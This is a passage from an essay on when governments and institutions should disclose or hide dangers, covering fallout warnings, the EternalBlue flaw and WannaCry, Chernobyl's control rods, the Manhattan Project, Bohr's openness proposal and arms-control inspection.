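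Meanwhile, the government was assuring the public that the tests posed no threat to health, according to *U.S. Warned Film Plants, Not Public, About Nuclear Fallout* (Wald, 1997). Some officials may have believed this, but anyone who said it knowing how poorly the government had checked the milk was still deceiving people about how well it had checked.

In 1997 the National Cancer Institute estimated that American children had received an average thyroid dose of 6 to 14 rad from the nuclear tests, compared with earlier official estimates of 0.2 to 0.4 rad. The institute expected 10,000 to 75,000 extra thyroid cancers. Since 5 to 10 per cent of thyroid cancers are fatal, that implies 500 to 7,500 deaths. Nobody can say with confidence which cases the tests caused, partly because doctors in those years also used X-rays and radium to treat minor complaints.

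The information that would have protected children was less sensitive than what the film makers got. Kodak most wanted the dates of the tests in advance, which the AEC often treated as secret. A dairy needed to know only where the fallout had come down, within a day or so of its landing. Anyone with a Geiger counter could find that out, and a college chemistry class in upstate New York did so by accident in April 1953. With that warning, farmers could have fed their cows stored hay or sold the milk for cheese or powder. Radioactive iodine loses half its strength every eight days, so after 40 days only about 3 per cent would have been left.

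Kodak received warnings because it had discovered the danger itself and could show what it had lost. Parents who had never heard of the danger did not know there was anything to complain about.

The Cancer Institute had its preliminary results about four years before it released them. Ortmeyer and Makhijani argue that it should have told health officials at once, because doing so would have caused no harm even if the final estimates had turned out lower. They probably ruled out harm too quickly. They wanted the information used to screen people for thyroid cancer, but an expert committee later advised against routine screening of those exposed because it might do more harm than good. People could still have used the information to decide for themselves whether to see a doctor.

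### The flaw behind WannaCry

The NSA used a hacking tool called EternalBlue to exploit a Windows flaw for more than five years. *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a Washington Post story carried by the Daily Herald, quotes a former employee who called the intelligence from the tool "unreal". Officials had also discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft. Another former employee said that if a target had discovered the tool and used it against the United States, the whole Defense Department would have been vulnerable.

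In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. The agency warned Microsoft after learning of the theft, and Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. The next month the group published EternalBlue, one of the stolen tools. On 12 May, attackers whom the United States later linked to North Korea used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. SC Magazine reported that WannaCry infected more than 300,000 computers, and Fortune (2017) reported infections in at least 150 countries. British hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments.

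The attackers bear most of the blame. Microsoft had written the faulty software, and many owners hadn't installed a two-month-old patch. But the NSA knew about a serious danger and others didn't. If it had told Microsoft five years earlier, most of the vulnerable computers would probably have had the patch by 2017.

The argument from consent applies more to the tool than to the flaw. The NSA created a new risk by building EternalBlue. Turning a flaw into an attack takes time and skill, but even a novice could use the finished tool once it leaked.

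Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, thought the government had handled the disclosure properly but had failed to tell the public how urgent the repair was. By then the Shadow Brokers had the tool and it had lost much of its intelligence value, so keeping quiet protected little.

### How the US government reviews the flaws it keeps

Since 2010 the United States has had a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to disclose such flaws. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes how it works. An agency that finds a flaw recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret. Other agencies, some of which attack computers and some of which defend them, have five days to respond, and they vote if they can't agree. If they keep the flaw secret, they reconsider the decision every year. They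 can also choose something in between, such as restricting how the government uses the flaw or telling only selected organisations.

The *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), the current charter, makes disclosure the default unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. Like Bok's presumptions, this puts the burden of proof on those who want to keep the flaw secret.

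Schneier on Security's *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks* infers from the Post's five-year figure that the NSA found the EternalBlue flaw after the process began. But until 2013 agencies failed to follow the process, and the NSA itself mostly reviewed the flaws it had found. In 2014 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) told the public that the process was biased towards disclosure, but did not mention the years before 2013. The statement may have been accurate about the rules, but it gave a misleading impression of how agencies had behaved.

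Outsiders still can't tell how well the process works. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports 39 disclosures for fiscal 2023, ten of them flaws that agencies had reviewed in earlier years. It doesn't report how many the makers then repaired, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that figure. The number of flaws kept is secret, but officials have said that they disclose more than 90 per cent of the flaws they review. If that held in 2023, they kept about four. However, flaws that agencies buy under a confidentiality agreement are exempt from review, and even a small number is not very reassuring, since EternalBlue was a single flaw.

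AI is weakening the case for keeping software flaws secret. If somebody else has a 5 per cent chance of finding a flaw each year, the chance over five years is 23 per cent. If AI raises the yearly chance to 30 per cent, the five-year chance becomes 83 per cent. The flaw is then more dangerous to leave unrepaired and less likely to stay useful. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports the cryptographer Matthew Green's argument that software companies may use AI to find and repair flaws before anyone can exploit them. Jason Healey and Michael Daniel argue in *After the Flood* (2026) that the review process has to change as AI uncovers far more flaws. The White House has also set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to share and repair flaws that AI finds (Hale, 2026, *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse*).

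Companies now make similar choices. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) objects that a single company with limited staff will miss things. If it misses a flaw in the software that runs a hospital, the people harmed will have had no say in the company's choice.

### What the replies justify

Defenders of secrecy can reply that disclosure may arm an attacker. This is a good reason to hide how a bomb works, but a warning about contaminated milk doesn't help anyone build one. Software flaws are a harder case, because describing a flaw comes close to explaining how to exploit it. If the NSA tells Microsoft enough to fix a flaw, the agency loses the use of it. Richard Ledgett, a former deputy director of the NSA, said that disclosing every flaw would be "unilateral disarmament". That is a serious argument for keeping some flaws secret, since other governments will keep theirs.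 It is weaker for a flaw like the one EternalBlue exploited, because a flaw in widely used software can yield more intelligence but also endangers more people if it gets out.

A warning can also cause harm. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, the evacuation killed far more people than the radiation did. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, report a run of outages in November 2026 at organisations including the Federal Aviation Administration and JPMorgan Chase, which suggested that the rush to repair flaws was causing failures. In 1962 the Federal Radiation Council, which set US radiation standards, argued that measures against fallout might do more harm than good. Its chairman later said that keeping milk off the market would have caused malnutrition.

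But there were substitutes for fresh milk, and state officials in Utah and Minnesota decided to divert contaminated supplies anyway. In 1957 Britain had ordered farmers to dump milk from 200 square miles around the Windscale nuclear plant after a fire there. The fire released less than a five-thousandth as much radioactive iodine as the American tests of the 1950s, though over a much smaller area. The risk of panic or a botched response is a reason to give people clear instructions with the warning. That risk can justify hiding a danger for a while if people can't yet do anything useful about it, as when a software maker needs a few weeks to prepare a fix.

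The military reply is that losing a war would have hurt the same people more. In the 1950s this was a powerful argument for testing weapons and for hiding their design. It supports hiding the danger only if people who knew about the fallout would have forced the government to stop the tests or move them. That may well have been so, but then the government kept people ignorant because it expected them to refuse, which is wrong according to the argument from consent. The government also had other choices. In 1948 an Air Force meteorologist advised that an East Coast site would be better because the winds mostly blow from the west, but the committee preferred a western site close to the weapons laboratories. Testing in the Pacific spared Americans some of the fallout but exposed other people to it. After a test in March 1954, 239 people in the Marshall Islands had to leave their homes.

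The reply has a different weakness in the NSA's case, because the harm fell mostly outside the country the agency serves. The intelligence from EternalBlue may have saved lives, but the victims of WannaCry included Brazilian tax offices and the Russian Interior Ministry.

Finally, people might accept in advance a rule that allows some secrets, just as drivers can accept unmarked police cars without knowing where they are. Suppose that nuclear tests lower everyone's chance of being killed in a war by 10 in 10,000. Fallout raises the chance of a fatal illness by 1 in 10,000 for most people and by 20 in 10,000 for people downwind. Warnings would remove three-quarters of the risk from fallout. The net gains, in lives per 10,000, are:

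| | Most people | People downwind |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 0 | 0 |
| Tests without warnings | 9 | −10 |
| Tests with warnings | 9.75 | 5 |

Someone who didn't know where they would live might choose bomb tests without warnings over no tests, because few people live downwind. But everyone does better with warnings, so nobody would choose a rule that hid the danger if the tests could go ahead with warnings. They could still all agree to keep the bomb's design secret.

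A rule that lets the government keep some software flaws secret can pass the same test among its own citizens, because warning them would end the intelligence gathering that helps protect them. The rule is much harder to justify to foreigners, who share the risk and may get none of the intelligence. Even citizens can accept or reject a rule only if they know it exists, and the US government kept its process for reviewing flaws secret until 2014.

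## Unchecked error and unchecked power

Bok thought secrecy could also damage the judgement of the people who keep the secret, by shutting out criticism that would correct them. Kirkus Reviews quotes her view that secrecy "both protects and thwarts moral perception, reasoning, and choice". It protects reasoning because people need some privacy to try out half-formed ideas. But if Bok is right about the damage, people who keep a dangerous technology secret are more likely to make mistakes with it and less likely to notice them.

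### The control rods at Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, reactor 4 at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test. Operators of this type of reactor, the RBMK, slowed the reaction by lowering neutron-absorbing rods into the core. Most of the rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorber, and graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water does. When a rod was fully out, its graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. Lowering the rod displaced that water, so the reaction at the bottom of the core could speed up before it slowed down. Under the wrong conditions, an emergency shutdown would briefly increase the reactor's power.

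Soviet engineers knew this more than two years before the accident. *Reasons and scale of the accident*, on the Chernobyl plant's own website, says that tests in December 1983 documented the effect at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's reactor 4 itself. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by a group of experts advising the UN's nuclear agency, says that the chief design engineer told the other RBMK plants about the problem and promised design changes, but made none. It adds that the plants did not adopt the new procedures he recommended, and that a planned limit on withdrawing rods completely never came into force. The view that the dangerous conditions would never occur was apparently widespread.

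The operators did have a rule that they had to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core, but they thought this was only to help them balance the power between different parts of it. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, said the same in Nuclear Engineering International. Dyatlov went to prison over the accident and had good reason to stress what the staff didn't know, but the IAEA reached a similar conclusion. People who don't know the reason for a rule are more likely to break it when it gets in their way, and on the night of the test the operators withdrew nearly all the rods.

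The IAEA's experts thought that lowering the rods again was probably decisive, though they could not be certain what started the surge. It is also unclear how much secrecy was to blame. The designers had told the plants about the defect, and the experts attributed much of the failure to poor communication, weak regulation and inadequate safety analysis.

Secrecy mattered more because it kept out foreign engineers. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts blamed the operators almost entirely and did not mention the defect, but they handed over data on the reactor's power and the positions of its rods. Some outside analysts found it hard to reproduce the surge from the official explanation, so they looked for another cause and, with only part of the data, suggested the rods. In 1987 Soviet experts acknowledged the effect, which insiders had discovered earlier and then apparently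 forgotten.

### Setting fire to the air

In the summer of 1942, physicists planning the American atomic bomb met in Berkeley, California. Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might be hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon concluded that this was extremely unlikely.

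Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, set out the calculation in a secret report dated August 1946, a year after the first test. They assumed that nitrogen reacts far more readily than they thought likely, and found that the air would still lose energy faster than it gained it. The losses were at least 1.6 times the gains, and the ratio fell that low only at temperatures that the bombs then under consideration could not reach. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

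A small group working in secret got a very important question right. Its members included some of the best physicists in the world, who argued freely with one another and would have died with everyone else if they had been wrong. Whether they had any right to take even a tiny risk on everyone's behalf is a separate question, about consent.

One success is weak evidence of how reliable such groups are. In March 1954, weapon designers at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had built the first atomic bombs, expected a hydrogen bomb test in the Marshall Islands to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, mainly because they had wrongly assumed that the more common form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react. The test forced islanders to leave their homes.

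Adding more checkers may not help if they all share a mistaken assumption. Suppose each checker has a 20 per cent chance of missing an error. If three of them work independently, the chance that they all miss it is 0.8 per cent. But if there is also a 5 per cent chance that a shared assumption hides the error from all of them, the chance that they all miss it rises to about 5.8 per cent, and adding more insiders cannot bring it below 5 per cent. Outsiders are useful partly because they may not share the assumption.

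Secrecy within the wartime bomb project was also dangerous. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled that workers at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium, did not know what the material was for and were storing it in ways that might have started a chain reaction. After a visiting physicist noticed, Los Alamos insisted that the plant couldn't be safe unless its staff understood the danger, and Feynman went to explain it. As at Chernobyl, the people handling the equipment had not been told about a danger that somebody else already knew about.

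### When outsiders look for flaws

Software companies sometimes hide how their products work, hoping attackers will find fewer flaws, a practice called security by obscurity. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) models how hackers respond. Good hackers report the flaws they find, and bad ones exploit or sell them. In the model, each hacker chooses a system to examine, and more skilled hackers are more likely to be the first to find a flaw. Closed systems are harder to examine than open ones, and bad hackers usually gain more from a flaw than good ones do.

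A simplified version has two equally skilled hackers and two systems, each with one flaw. Each hacker has a 20 per cent chance of being bad. Finding a flaw first is worth 10 to a bad hacker and 3 to a good one. If both systems are open, each hacker picks one at random. If one is closed and costs 2 to examine, bad hackers choose the closed system and good hackers choose the open one. A bad hacker expects 10 × 0.9 − 2 = 7 from the closed system, where they will probably face no competition, and 10 × 0.6 = 6 from the open one. A good hacker expects 0.7 from the closed system and 1.8 from the open one.

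| | Bad hacker finds the flaw first | Good hacker finds it first | Nobody looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either system, if both are open | 15% | 60% | 25% |
| The closed system, if one is closed | 36% | 0% | 64% |
| The open system, if the other is closed | 0% | 96% | 4% |

Closing a system more than doubles the chance that a bad hacker will find its flaw first. It also makes the other system safer, because bad hackers switch to the closed one.

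Secrecy does work in this example if it makes the system hard enough to examine. If the cost of examining it is above 5, which is half of what a bad hacker would gain, even bad hackers prefer to compete over the open system, and nobody examines the closed one. In the full model, with many hackers and systems, Park and Park prove that good hackers are more likely to find the flaws first in open systems than in closed ones. The proof assumes that there are enough hackers, that bad hackers are more common among those with the most to gain, and that at least some good hackers can examine open systems at no cost.

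The model ends when somebody finds a flaw, and it counts a good hacker's discovery as a success. That assumption would have been too optimistic for the flaws Mythos found, because repairs lagged far behind discovery.

The result depends on many outsiders being able to find flaws and willing to report them, and on owners being able to make repairs. Few people outside the nuclear industry could have analysed an RBMK reactor. But hardly anyone stood to gain by exploiting the defect in its control rods, so publishing it would have carried much less risk than publishing a software flaw. The case for openness may therefore be stronger for such defects than for software flaws.

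The case for outside review is much weaker for the design of a weapon. Someone who studies a bomb's design may find a mistake, but may also learn how to build one, and no repair can protect the cities it could destroy. Outsiders could still check a calculation of whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere if it left out the details of the bomb's design.

### Kant's publicity test

Even if insiders make no mistakes, they may use a secret to do things that the public would not allow. Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it could not be made public. In one of his examples, a large state that plans to absorb a small neighbour fails this test because, if it announced its principle, other small states would unite against it or rival powers would intervene, and the plan would collapse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's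 *Publicity* (2005) explains that a policy can pass the test and still be wrong.

But a state too powerful to resist could safely announce the same plan. And if police announced the date of a raid on the mafia, they would find nobody there, even though the raid is not unjust.

The philosopher David Luban suggests an answer to the second problem in his 1996 essay *The Publicity Principle*. The fact that publicity would defeat a plan is a sign of injustice only if those who would defeat it have at least partly good moral reasons. The small states have such reasons, but the mafia does not.

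Luban also points out that the result depends on how broadly the principle is stated. Police could not announce that they will raid a particular house on Tuesday without ruining the raid, but they could announce a policy of keeping raid dates secret. An official who chooses the wording can make almost any policy pass by stating it generally enough. The government could publish the principle that it "may do secretly whatever national security requires", but citizens would learn very little from it about what they were accepting.

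Officials who apply the test in private must also imagine how the public would react, and they may be too confident that it would approve. To correct for this, Luban proposes making it more likely that policies will actually become public.

The Victorian utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick took almost the opposite view. He thought an act might be right if done secretly but wrong if done openly, because other people would copy it badly. He added that this opinion should itself be kept fairly secret. Luban called this "conspiratorial utilitarianism". A government that followed it would keep secrets and also hide its reasons for keeping them, so citizens could not object to either.

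### Deciding in public what to keep secret

*Democratic Secrecy* (1999), by the political theorist Dennis Thompson, describes a conflict within democracy. Citizens can't hold officials to account for policies they don't know about, but some policies that citizens may want would fail if they were public. Thompson proposes that the decision to keep something secret should itself be public. In an earlier book, Thompson and Amy Gutmann argued that a government may hide the details of a policy, but not the policy itself or the fact that it is hiding the details. This lets citizens debate the policy beforehand and examine the details afterwards.

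Sagar's *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* applies this rule to secret prisons. A government would need public approval to have such prisons, but it could keep quiet about any particular one. Sagar doubts that the rule can restrain a government determined to avoid it, because explaining why a secret is necessary may reveal part of the secret. The same executive that the public wants to check usually decides how much it can safely explain.

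Sagar's example is the total budget of the American intelligence agencies. Officials refused for decades to publish it, arguing that the figure would start a debate that would expose the details. But the government released the totals for 1997 and 1998, and has published one every year since 2007, without having to publish the details. The officials' prediction was at least exaggerated, which supports Sagar's point that the executive is a poor judge of how much it can safely disclose.

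Having legislators or judges examine secrets on the public's behalf creates other problems. American judges usually defer to officials about the harm that disclosure would do, because they think officials know more about it. Legislators depend on the executive for information, but most members of the Senate Intelligence Committee learned about a warrantless wiretapping programme from the press.

Sagar argues that better access would not solve the whole problem. Overseers from the president's party might protect the president, while opponents might abuse their access to embarrass the government. Overseers also work in secret, so citizens cannot tell whether they are doing their job properly. Reviewing decisions years later avoids some of these problems, but the executive can delay the release of documents, and the harm may already have happened by then.

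That leaves leaks, which do not depend on the executive's good faith. Sagar doesn't think a democracy can make them legal, since this would let any official overrule the government about what to keep secret. Leakers and reporters are unelected, and readers can't check an anonymous source. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Judith Miller of the New York Times used anonymous sources for reports about Iraqi weapons that turned out not to exist. Other journalists later exposed the weaknesses in those reports, which Sagar takes as some evidence that a competitive press can police itself, but they did so after the war had begun. In *Secrets and Leaks*, Sagar (2013) concludes that the public should tolerate leaks but treat them with suspicion.

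### The atomic bomb and Congress

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion, and for most of the war almost nobody in Congress knew what the money was for. In June 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator leading an investigation into military waste, asked about one of the project's sites. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told him it was part of a secret project, and Truman agreed to leave it alone. In 1944 Stimson and other officials told a handful of congressional leaders about the bomb so that Congress would fund it without debate. A few members of the House Appropriations Committee visited the project's Oak Ridge site in 1945.

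Meanwhile Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, the month before its first test. American officials did not know about Fuchs, but they had known since 1943 that Soviet agents were seeking information about the work in Berkeley.

The project still had good reason to hide from Germany. Kant's test, as Luban interprets it, allows this, because Nazi Germany would not have had good moral reasons for defeating the project. The secrecy towards Congress is harder to justify under this test. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, later said that one aim of its security was to keep information from Congress, which might interfere. Legislators who refused to pay for a weapon would have been using their constitutional powers, so a principle of hiding expensive projects from legislators in case they say no would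 fail the test. But telling all 531 members would have created a serious risk that Germany would hear about the bomb, and hiding it from them for that reason could pass.

Thompson's rule would have required a public decision before the project began. Congress could have openly voted a large sum for secret weapons, named a committee to supervise it and set a date for a full account. The project took less than 1 per cent of American war spending, so a general budget heading need not have revealed that the money was for a bomb. The government published a long technical history of the project on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Citizens could then review the project, but too late to influence how the bombs were used.

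Sagar would probably expect such a committee to have deferred to Stimson, as Truman did in 1943. It would also have depended on Groves for information. Even so, it could have asked useful questions. By the end of 1944, American investigators in Europe had found that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb, which removed the original reason for hurrying. Very few people were in a position to ask whether that should change the plan, or to consider Niels Bohr's proposal to approach the Soviet Union before the bomb was ready.

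Leaks could hardly have made up for the lack of oversight. If Congress had learned of the project from a newspaper before Germany surrendered, Germany would have learned of it too. Fuchs's leak reached Moscow but not American voters. Truman, who had dropped the inquiry in 1943, became president on 12 April 1945 and received a full briefing on the bomb thirteen days later, less than three months before the first test.

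## Openness between rivals and how it could be checked

Physicists tried to keep the science of the atomic bomb from Germany before any government took much interest in it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, began thinking about nuclear chain reactions in 1933. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with each other. His British colleagues thought that his chain reaction wouldn't work and that secrecy had no place in science. Weart describes in *Scientists with a secret* how Szilard tried again after news of uranium fission reached New York in January 1939.

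### Szilard's campaign

A chain reaction is possible only if each splitting nucleus releases enough neutrons to split others. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, a physicist in Paris who was likely to investigate this. He warned that they might have to stop publishing, and said he would cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, also wrote to Joliot that week but didn't mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

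The Columbia physicists had found the same thing, and asked the *Physical Review* to hold their papers. Szilard and his friends then proposed a pact. Physicists would send papers to journals to establish who made each discovery first, the journals would delay printing them, and laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Leading British physicists agreed. Fermi disliked the idea but had accepted a majority decision to delay.

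Joliot refused, partly because a news story had led his team to believe that the Americans had already announced the discovery. The story was about a different and harmless source of neutrons. The French also believed in open science, expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany anyway, and feared losing credit and funding to anyone who broke the pact. They had reason to fear a breach. If six laboratories each have a 90 per cent chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all six do is only 53 per cent, and a laboratory that expects another to publish has a reason to publish first.

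In April the French team published a paper estimating that each fission releases three or four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Weart links it to the start of official research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

Szilard had more success in 1940. Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant graphite could be used in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested hiding the result, but kept it secret after a senior colleague asked him to. Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper predicting that reactors would produce a new fissionable element, later called plutonium. In June two Berkeley physicists published the first step of that process without seeing its connection to fission. The physicist Gregory Breit then persuaded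 journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of scientists, which withheld the sensitive ones. Breit expected to publish them eventually with their original dates, so authors would not lose credit. APS News (2024) describes letters in which three leading physicists later debated when to publish the papers.

Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's carbon measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German experiments had wrongly suggested that carbon absorbs too many neutrons, so the German project relied on deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it. But even with Fermi's figure, Germany would still have needed extremely pure graphite, a way to extract plutonium and a working bomb design. The censorship may well have kept Germany from building a reactor, but it is much less clear that it prevented a German bomb.

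The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from Western journals and inferred that the research had become secret. In 1942 he urged Stalin to start work on a bomb.

### Bohr's argument for telling a rival

Szilard wanted to hide knowledge from a government that was about to start a war. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, had to consider what to tell an ally that would probably become a rival. Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943, joined the Anglo-American bomb project and gave President Roosevelt a memorandum in the summer of 1944. Bohr (1950), in *Open Letter to the United Nations*, quotes much of it. The argument goes roughly like this:

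1. The secret can't last. The project had turned out smaller than expected, and making bombs would get easier, so any large industrial country could eventually do it.
2. Countries that suspect one another of secret work will race, and the race will endanger all of them, including the leader.
3. Only international control can prevent the race, and control requires countries to open their science, industry and military preparations to one another.
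4. Countries will accept this only if they trust one another, and an offer made before the bomb is ready will win more trust than one made afterwards.
5. The leader should therefore approach its future rival early.

Bohr was in a hurry because of the fourth premise. He warned that a later approach might look like "an attempt at coercion". An early one would not have to reveal how the bomb worked, or even that anybody was close to building one. The allies could begin by asking what each would do if the widely known possibilities of atomic physics came true.

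By 1950 the Soviet Union had its own atomic bomb, and Bohr was calling for "an open world" in which every country could learn about conditions and military preparations in every other. He thought that even a rejected offer would help, because a government that refused would be admitting that it lacked confidence in its own cause. This is close to the unravelling argument, but a government may also refuse because it fears spies or wants to hide its weakness.

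In June 1945 a committee at the Metallurgical Laboratory, the bomb project's Chicago laboratory, made a similar case. The *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945), known as the Franck Report after the committee's chairman, James Franck, argued that the bomb could remain a secret weapon for a few years at most, because scientists in other countries knew the facts behind it. The committee wanted the United States to reveal the bomb by demonstrating it in an uninhabited place, which it believed would make it easier to reach an agreement on control than a surprise attack on Japan would.

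The committee also argued that if control was hopeless, the United States should put off the start of the race for as long as possible to increase its lead (reprinted in Arms Control Wonk, 2011). It therefore opposed an early attack on Japan in either case, but its case for revealing the bomb, like Bohr's, depended on whether an agreement was possible. If the Soviet Union was never going to accept control, an early approach might only have given it a reason to hurry.

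### The offer nobody made

Churchill's 1944 meeting with Bohr went badly. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, recalled in the New York Review of Books in 1964 that Churchill bickered with his scientific adviser and that Bohr could hardly talk. Roosevelt was more encouraging, but that September he and Churchill initialled a note that rejected telling the world about the project and called for a close watch on Bohr. Oppenheimer thought they had misunderstood Bohr's proposal, which was to approach Stalin privately.

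Refusing was still defensible, because even a few years of monopoly might have helped in bargaining over post-war Europe, and Stalin might have taken the offer as a reason to speed up Soviet work.

Stalin already knew from his spies that his allies were building a bomb and hiding it from him. An early approach would have told him little new except that they were willing to talk, so it would have put less at risk than Churchill supposed. But since his allies didn't know how much he knew, they would have thought they were giving something up, and that might have made the offer more convincing.

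After the Second World War, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of 1946 recommended giving dangerous atomic work to an international agency, because secret national programmes would be a constant source of fear. It accepted that this would end the American monopoly sooner. Bernard Baruch took a revised plan to the United Nations that June. The new version added punishments that no country could veto and let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed.

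This failure fits Bohr's warning that a late offer would look like coercion. It also fits the view that Stalin would never have let foreign inspectors in. Suppose you start out thinking there was a 20 per cent chance that Stalin would have accepted an early offer. If he would have, there was still perhaps an 80 per cent chance that he would reject Baruch's plan. If he wouldn't have, he was certain to reject it. His rejection then lowers your estimate only to:

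(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.17

There is more evidence about some of Bohr's other premises. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, so the secret did last only a few years, though spies helped the Soviets. The Soviet project was modest during the war and became a crash programme after Hiroshima, which suggests that the bomb's use drove the race at least as much as the secrecy did. But nobody can know how Stalin would have answered an offer he never received. Oppenheimer, who admired Bohr, said that nothing he knew about Stalin gave "any shred of hope".

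Mikhail Gorbachev, a later Soviet leader, was more willing to open up. In the University of Copenhagen's *Abstracts for Open World Conference 2025* (2025), the physicist Frank von Hippel credits Gorbachev's adviser Evgeny Velikhov with opening Soviet nuclear weapons and missile-defence programmes to foreign scrutiny between 1986 and 1989. Von Hippel thinks this helped to end the arms race. But Gorbachev already wanted to end it, so the episode doesn't show that openness can win over an unwilling leader.

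### How much inspection a deal needs

Fearon's puzzle about war also applies to arms races, since both sides could save the expense by agreeing to limit their weapons. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other would cheat. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is incomplete, because a country could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere. But inspectors who can find a hidden weapon will also see things that would help an attacker.

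In a simplified version of their model, North promises not to build a weapon and South checks. Let t be the probability that South catches North if it cheats. Suppose cheating gains North 4 if South misses it and costs North 6 if South catches it. North will keep its promise if:

4(1 − t) ≤ 6t, so t ≥ 0.4

Inspections also give South military information, and suppose that exploiting it would be worth a × t to South. If the deal itself is worth 3 to South, South will keep to it only if:

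a × t ≤ 3

A deal exists if some level of inspection satisfies both conditions. If a is 5, any t from 0.4 to 0.6 works. If a is 10, South would exploit any inspections with t above 0.3, and a t of 0.3 or less is too low to stop North from cheating, so no deal is possible.

South has to watch North more closely if North could build the weapon quickly or if the weapon would greatly shift the balance of power. Inspections are more dangerous to North if the weapon would be kept near other secrets. Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal would always be possible, however tempting cheating was, if inspections revealed nothing except cheating. If South's satellites and spies can already detect enough, North doesn't have to admit inspectors.

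Between the world wars, the great powers signed naval treaties that limited battleships without any inspections, because a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide. They failed to limit air forces, partly because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military aircraft, and only inspectors could monitor that switch. Britain opposed inspections because they would have exposed how few military supplies it had. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

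In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. American officials later decided they couldn't accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have seen too much. The two sides agreed on a treaty in 1987 after finding less intrusive methods. At one factory, for example, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the site was the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles.

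Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most disputed case. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while trying to help overthrow him. Most of the inspections that Iraq obstructed involved that office or similarly sensitive sites. Coe and Vaynman conclude that Saddam obstructed them to protect his regime, and reject the theory that he was bluffing to deter Iran. Their conclusion is hard to reconcile with what he told the FBI, though a prisoner's account may be unreliable. Iraq readmitted inspectors in 2002 but was still invaded.

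Officials may exaggerate what inspectors would learn. Soviet leaders eventually concluded that their military had resisted inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect its strength. Coe and Vaynman judge the severity of the trade-off between openness and security mainly from what officials believed, so their evidence is better at explaining why governments refused deals than at showing that they were right to refuse. The arms races they study account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

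### Confirming one fact and hiding the rest

An impartial inspector could look at everything and report only whether a country was complying. But the CIA infiltrated the Iraq inspections, which shows why a country might not trust such an inspector. A safer method would avoid collecting the secret information.

Nuclear treaties have limited missiles, submarines and bombers rather than the warheads themselves, partly because checking a warhead might reveal its design, as the Princeton Alumni Weekly explains. One solution is to have a computer examine the warhead and show only a green or red light. The owner must then trust that the computer won't leak the design, and the inspector must trust that the owner hasn't rigged it.

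In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston suggest a method based on zero-knowledge proofs, which let one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In their example, Alice has two bags of marbles and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and checks that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair, and Bob counts the marbles in both. If the totals are equal, the bags held the same number, but Bob can't work out from a total of 653 whether each bag held 40 marbles or 60.

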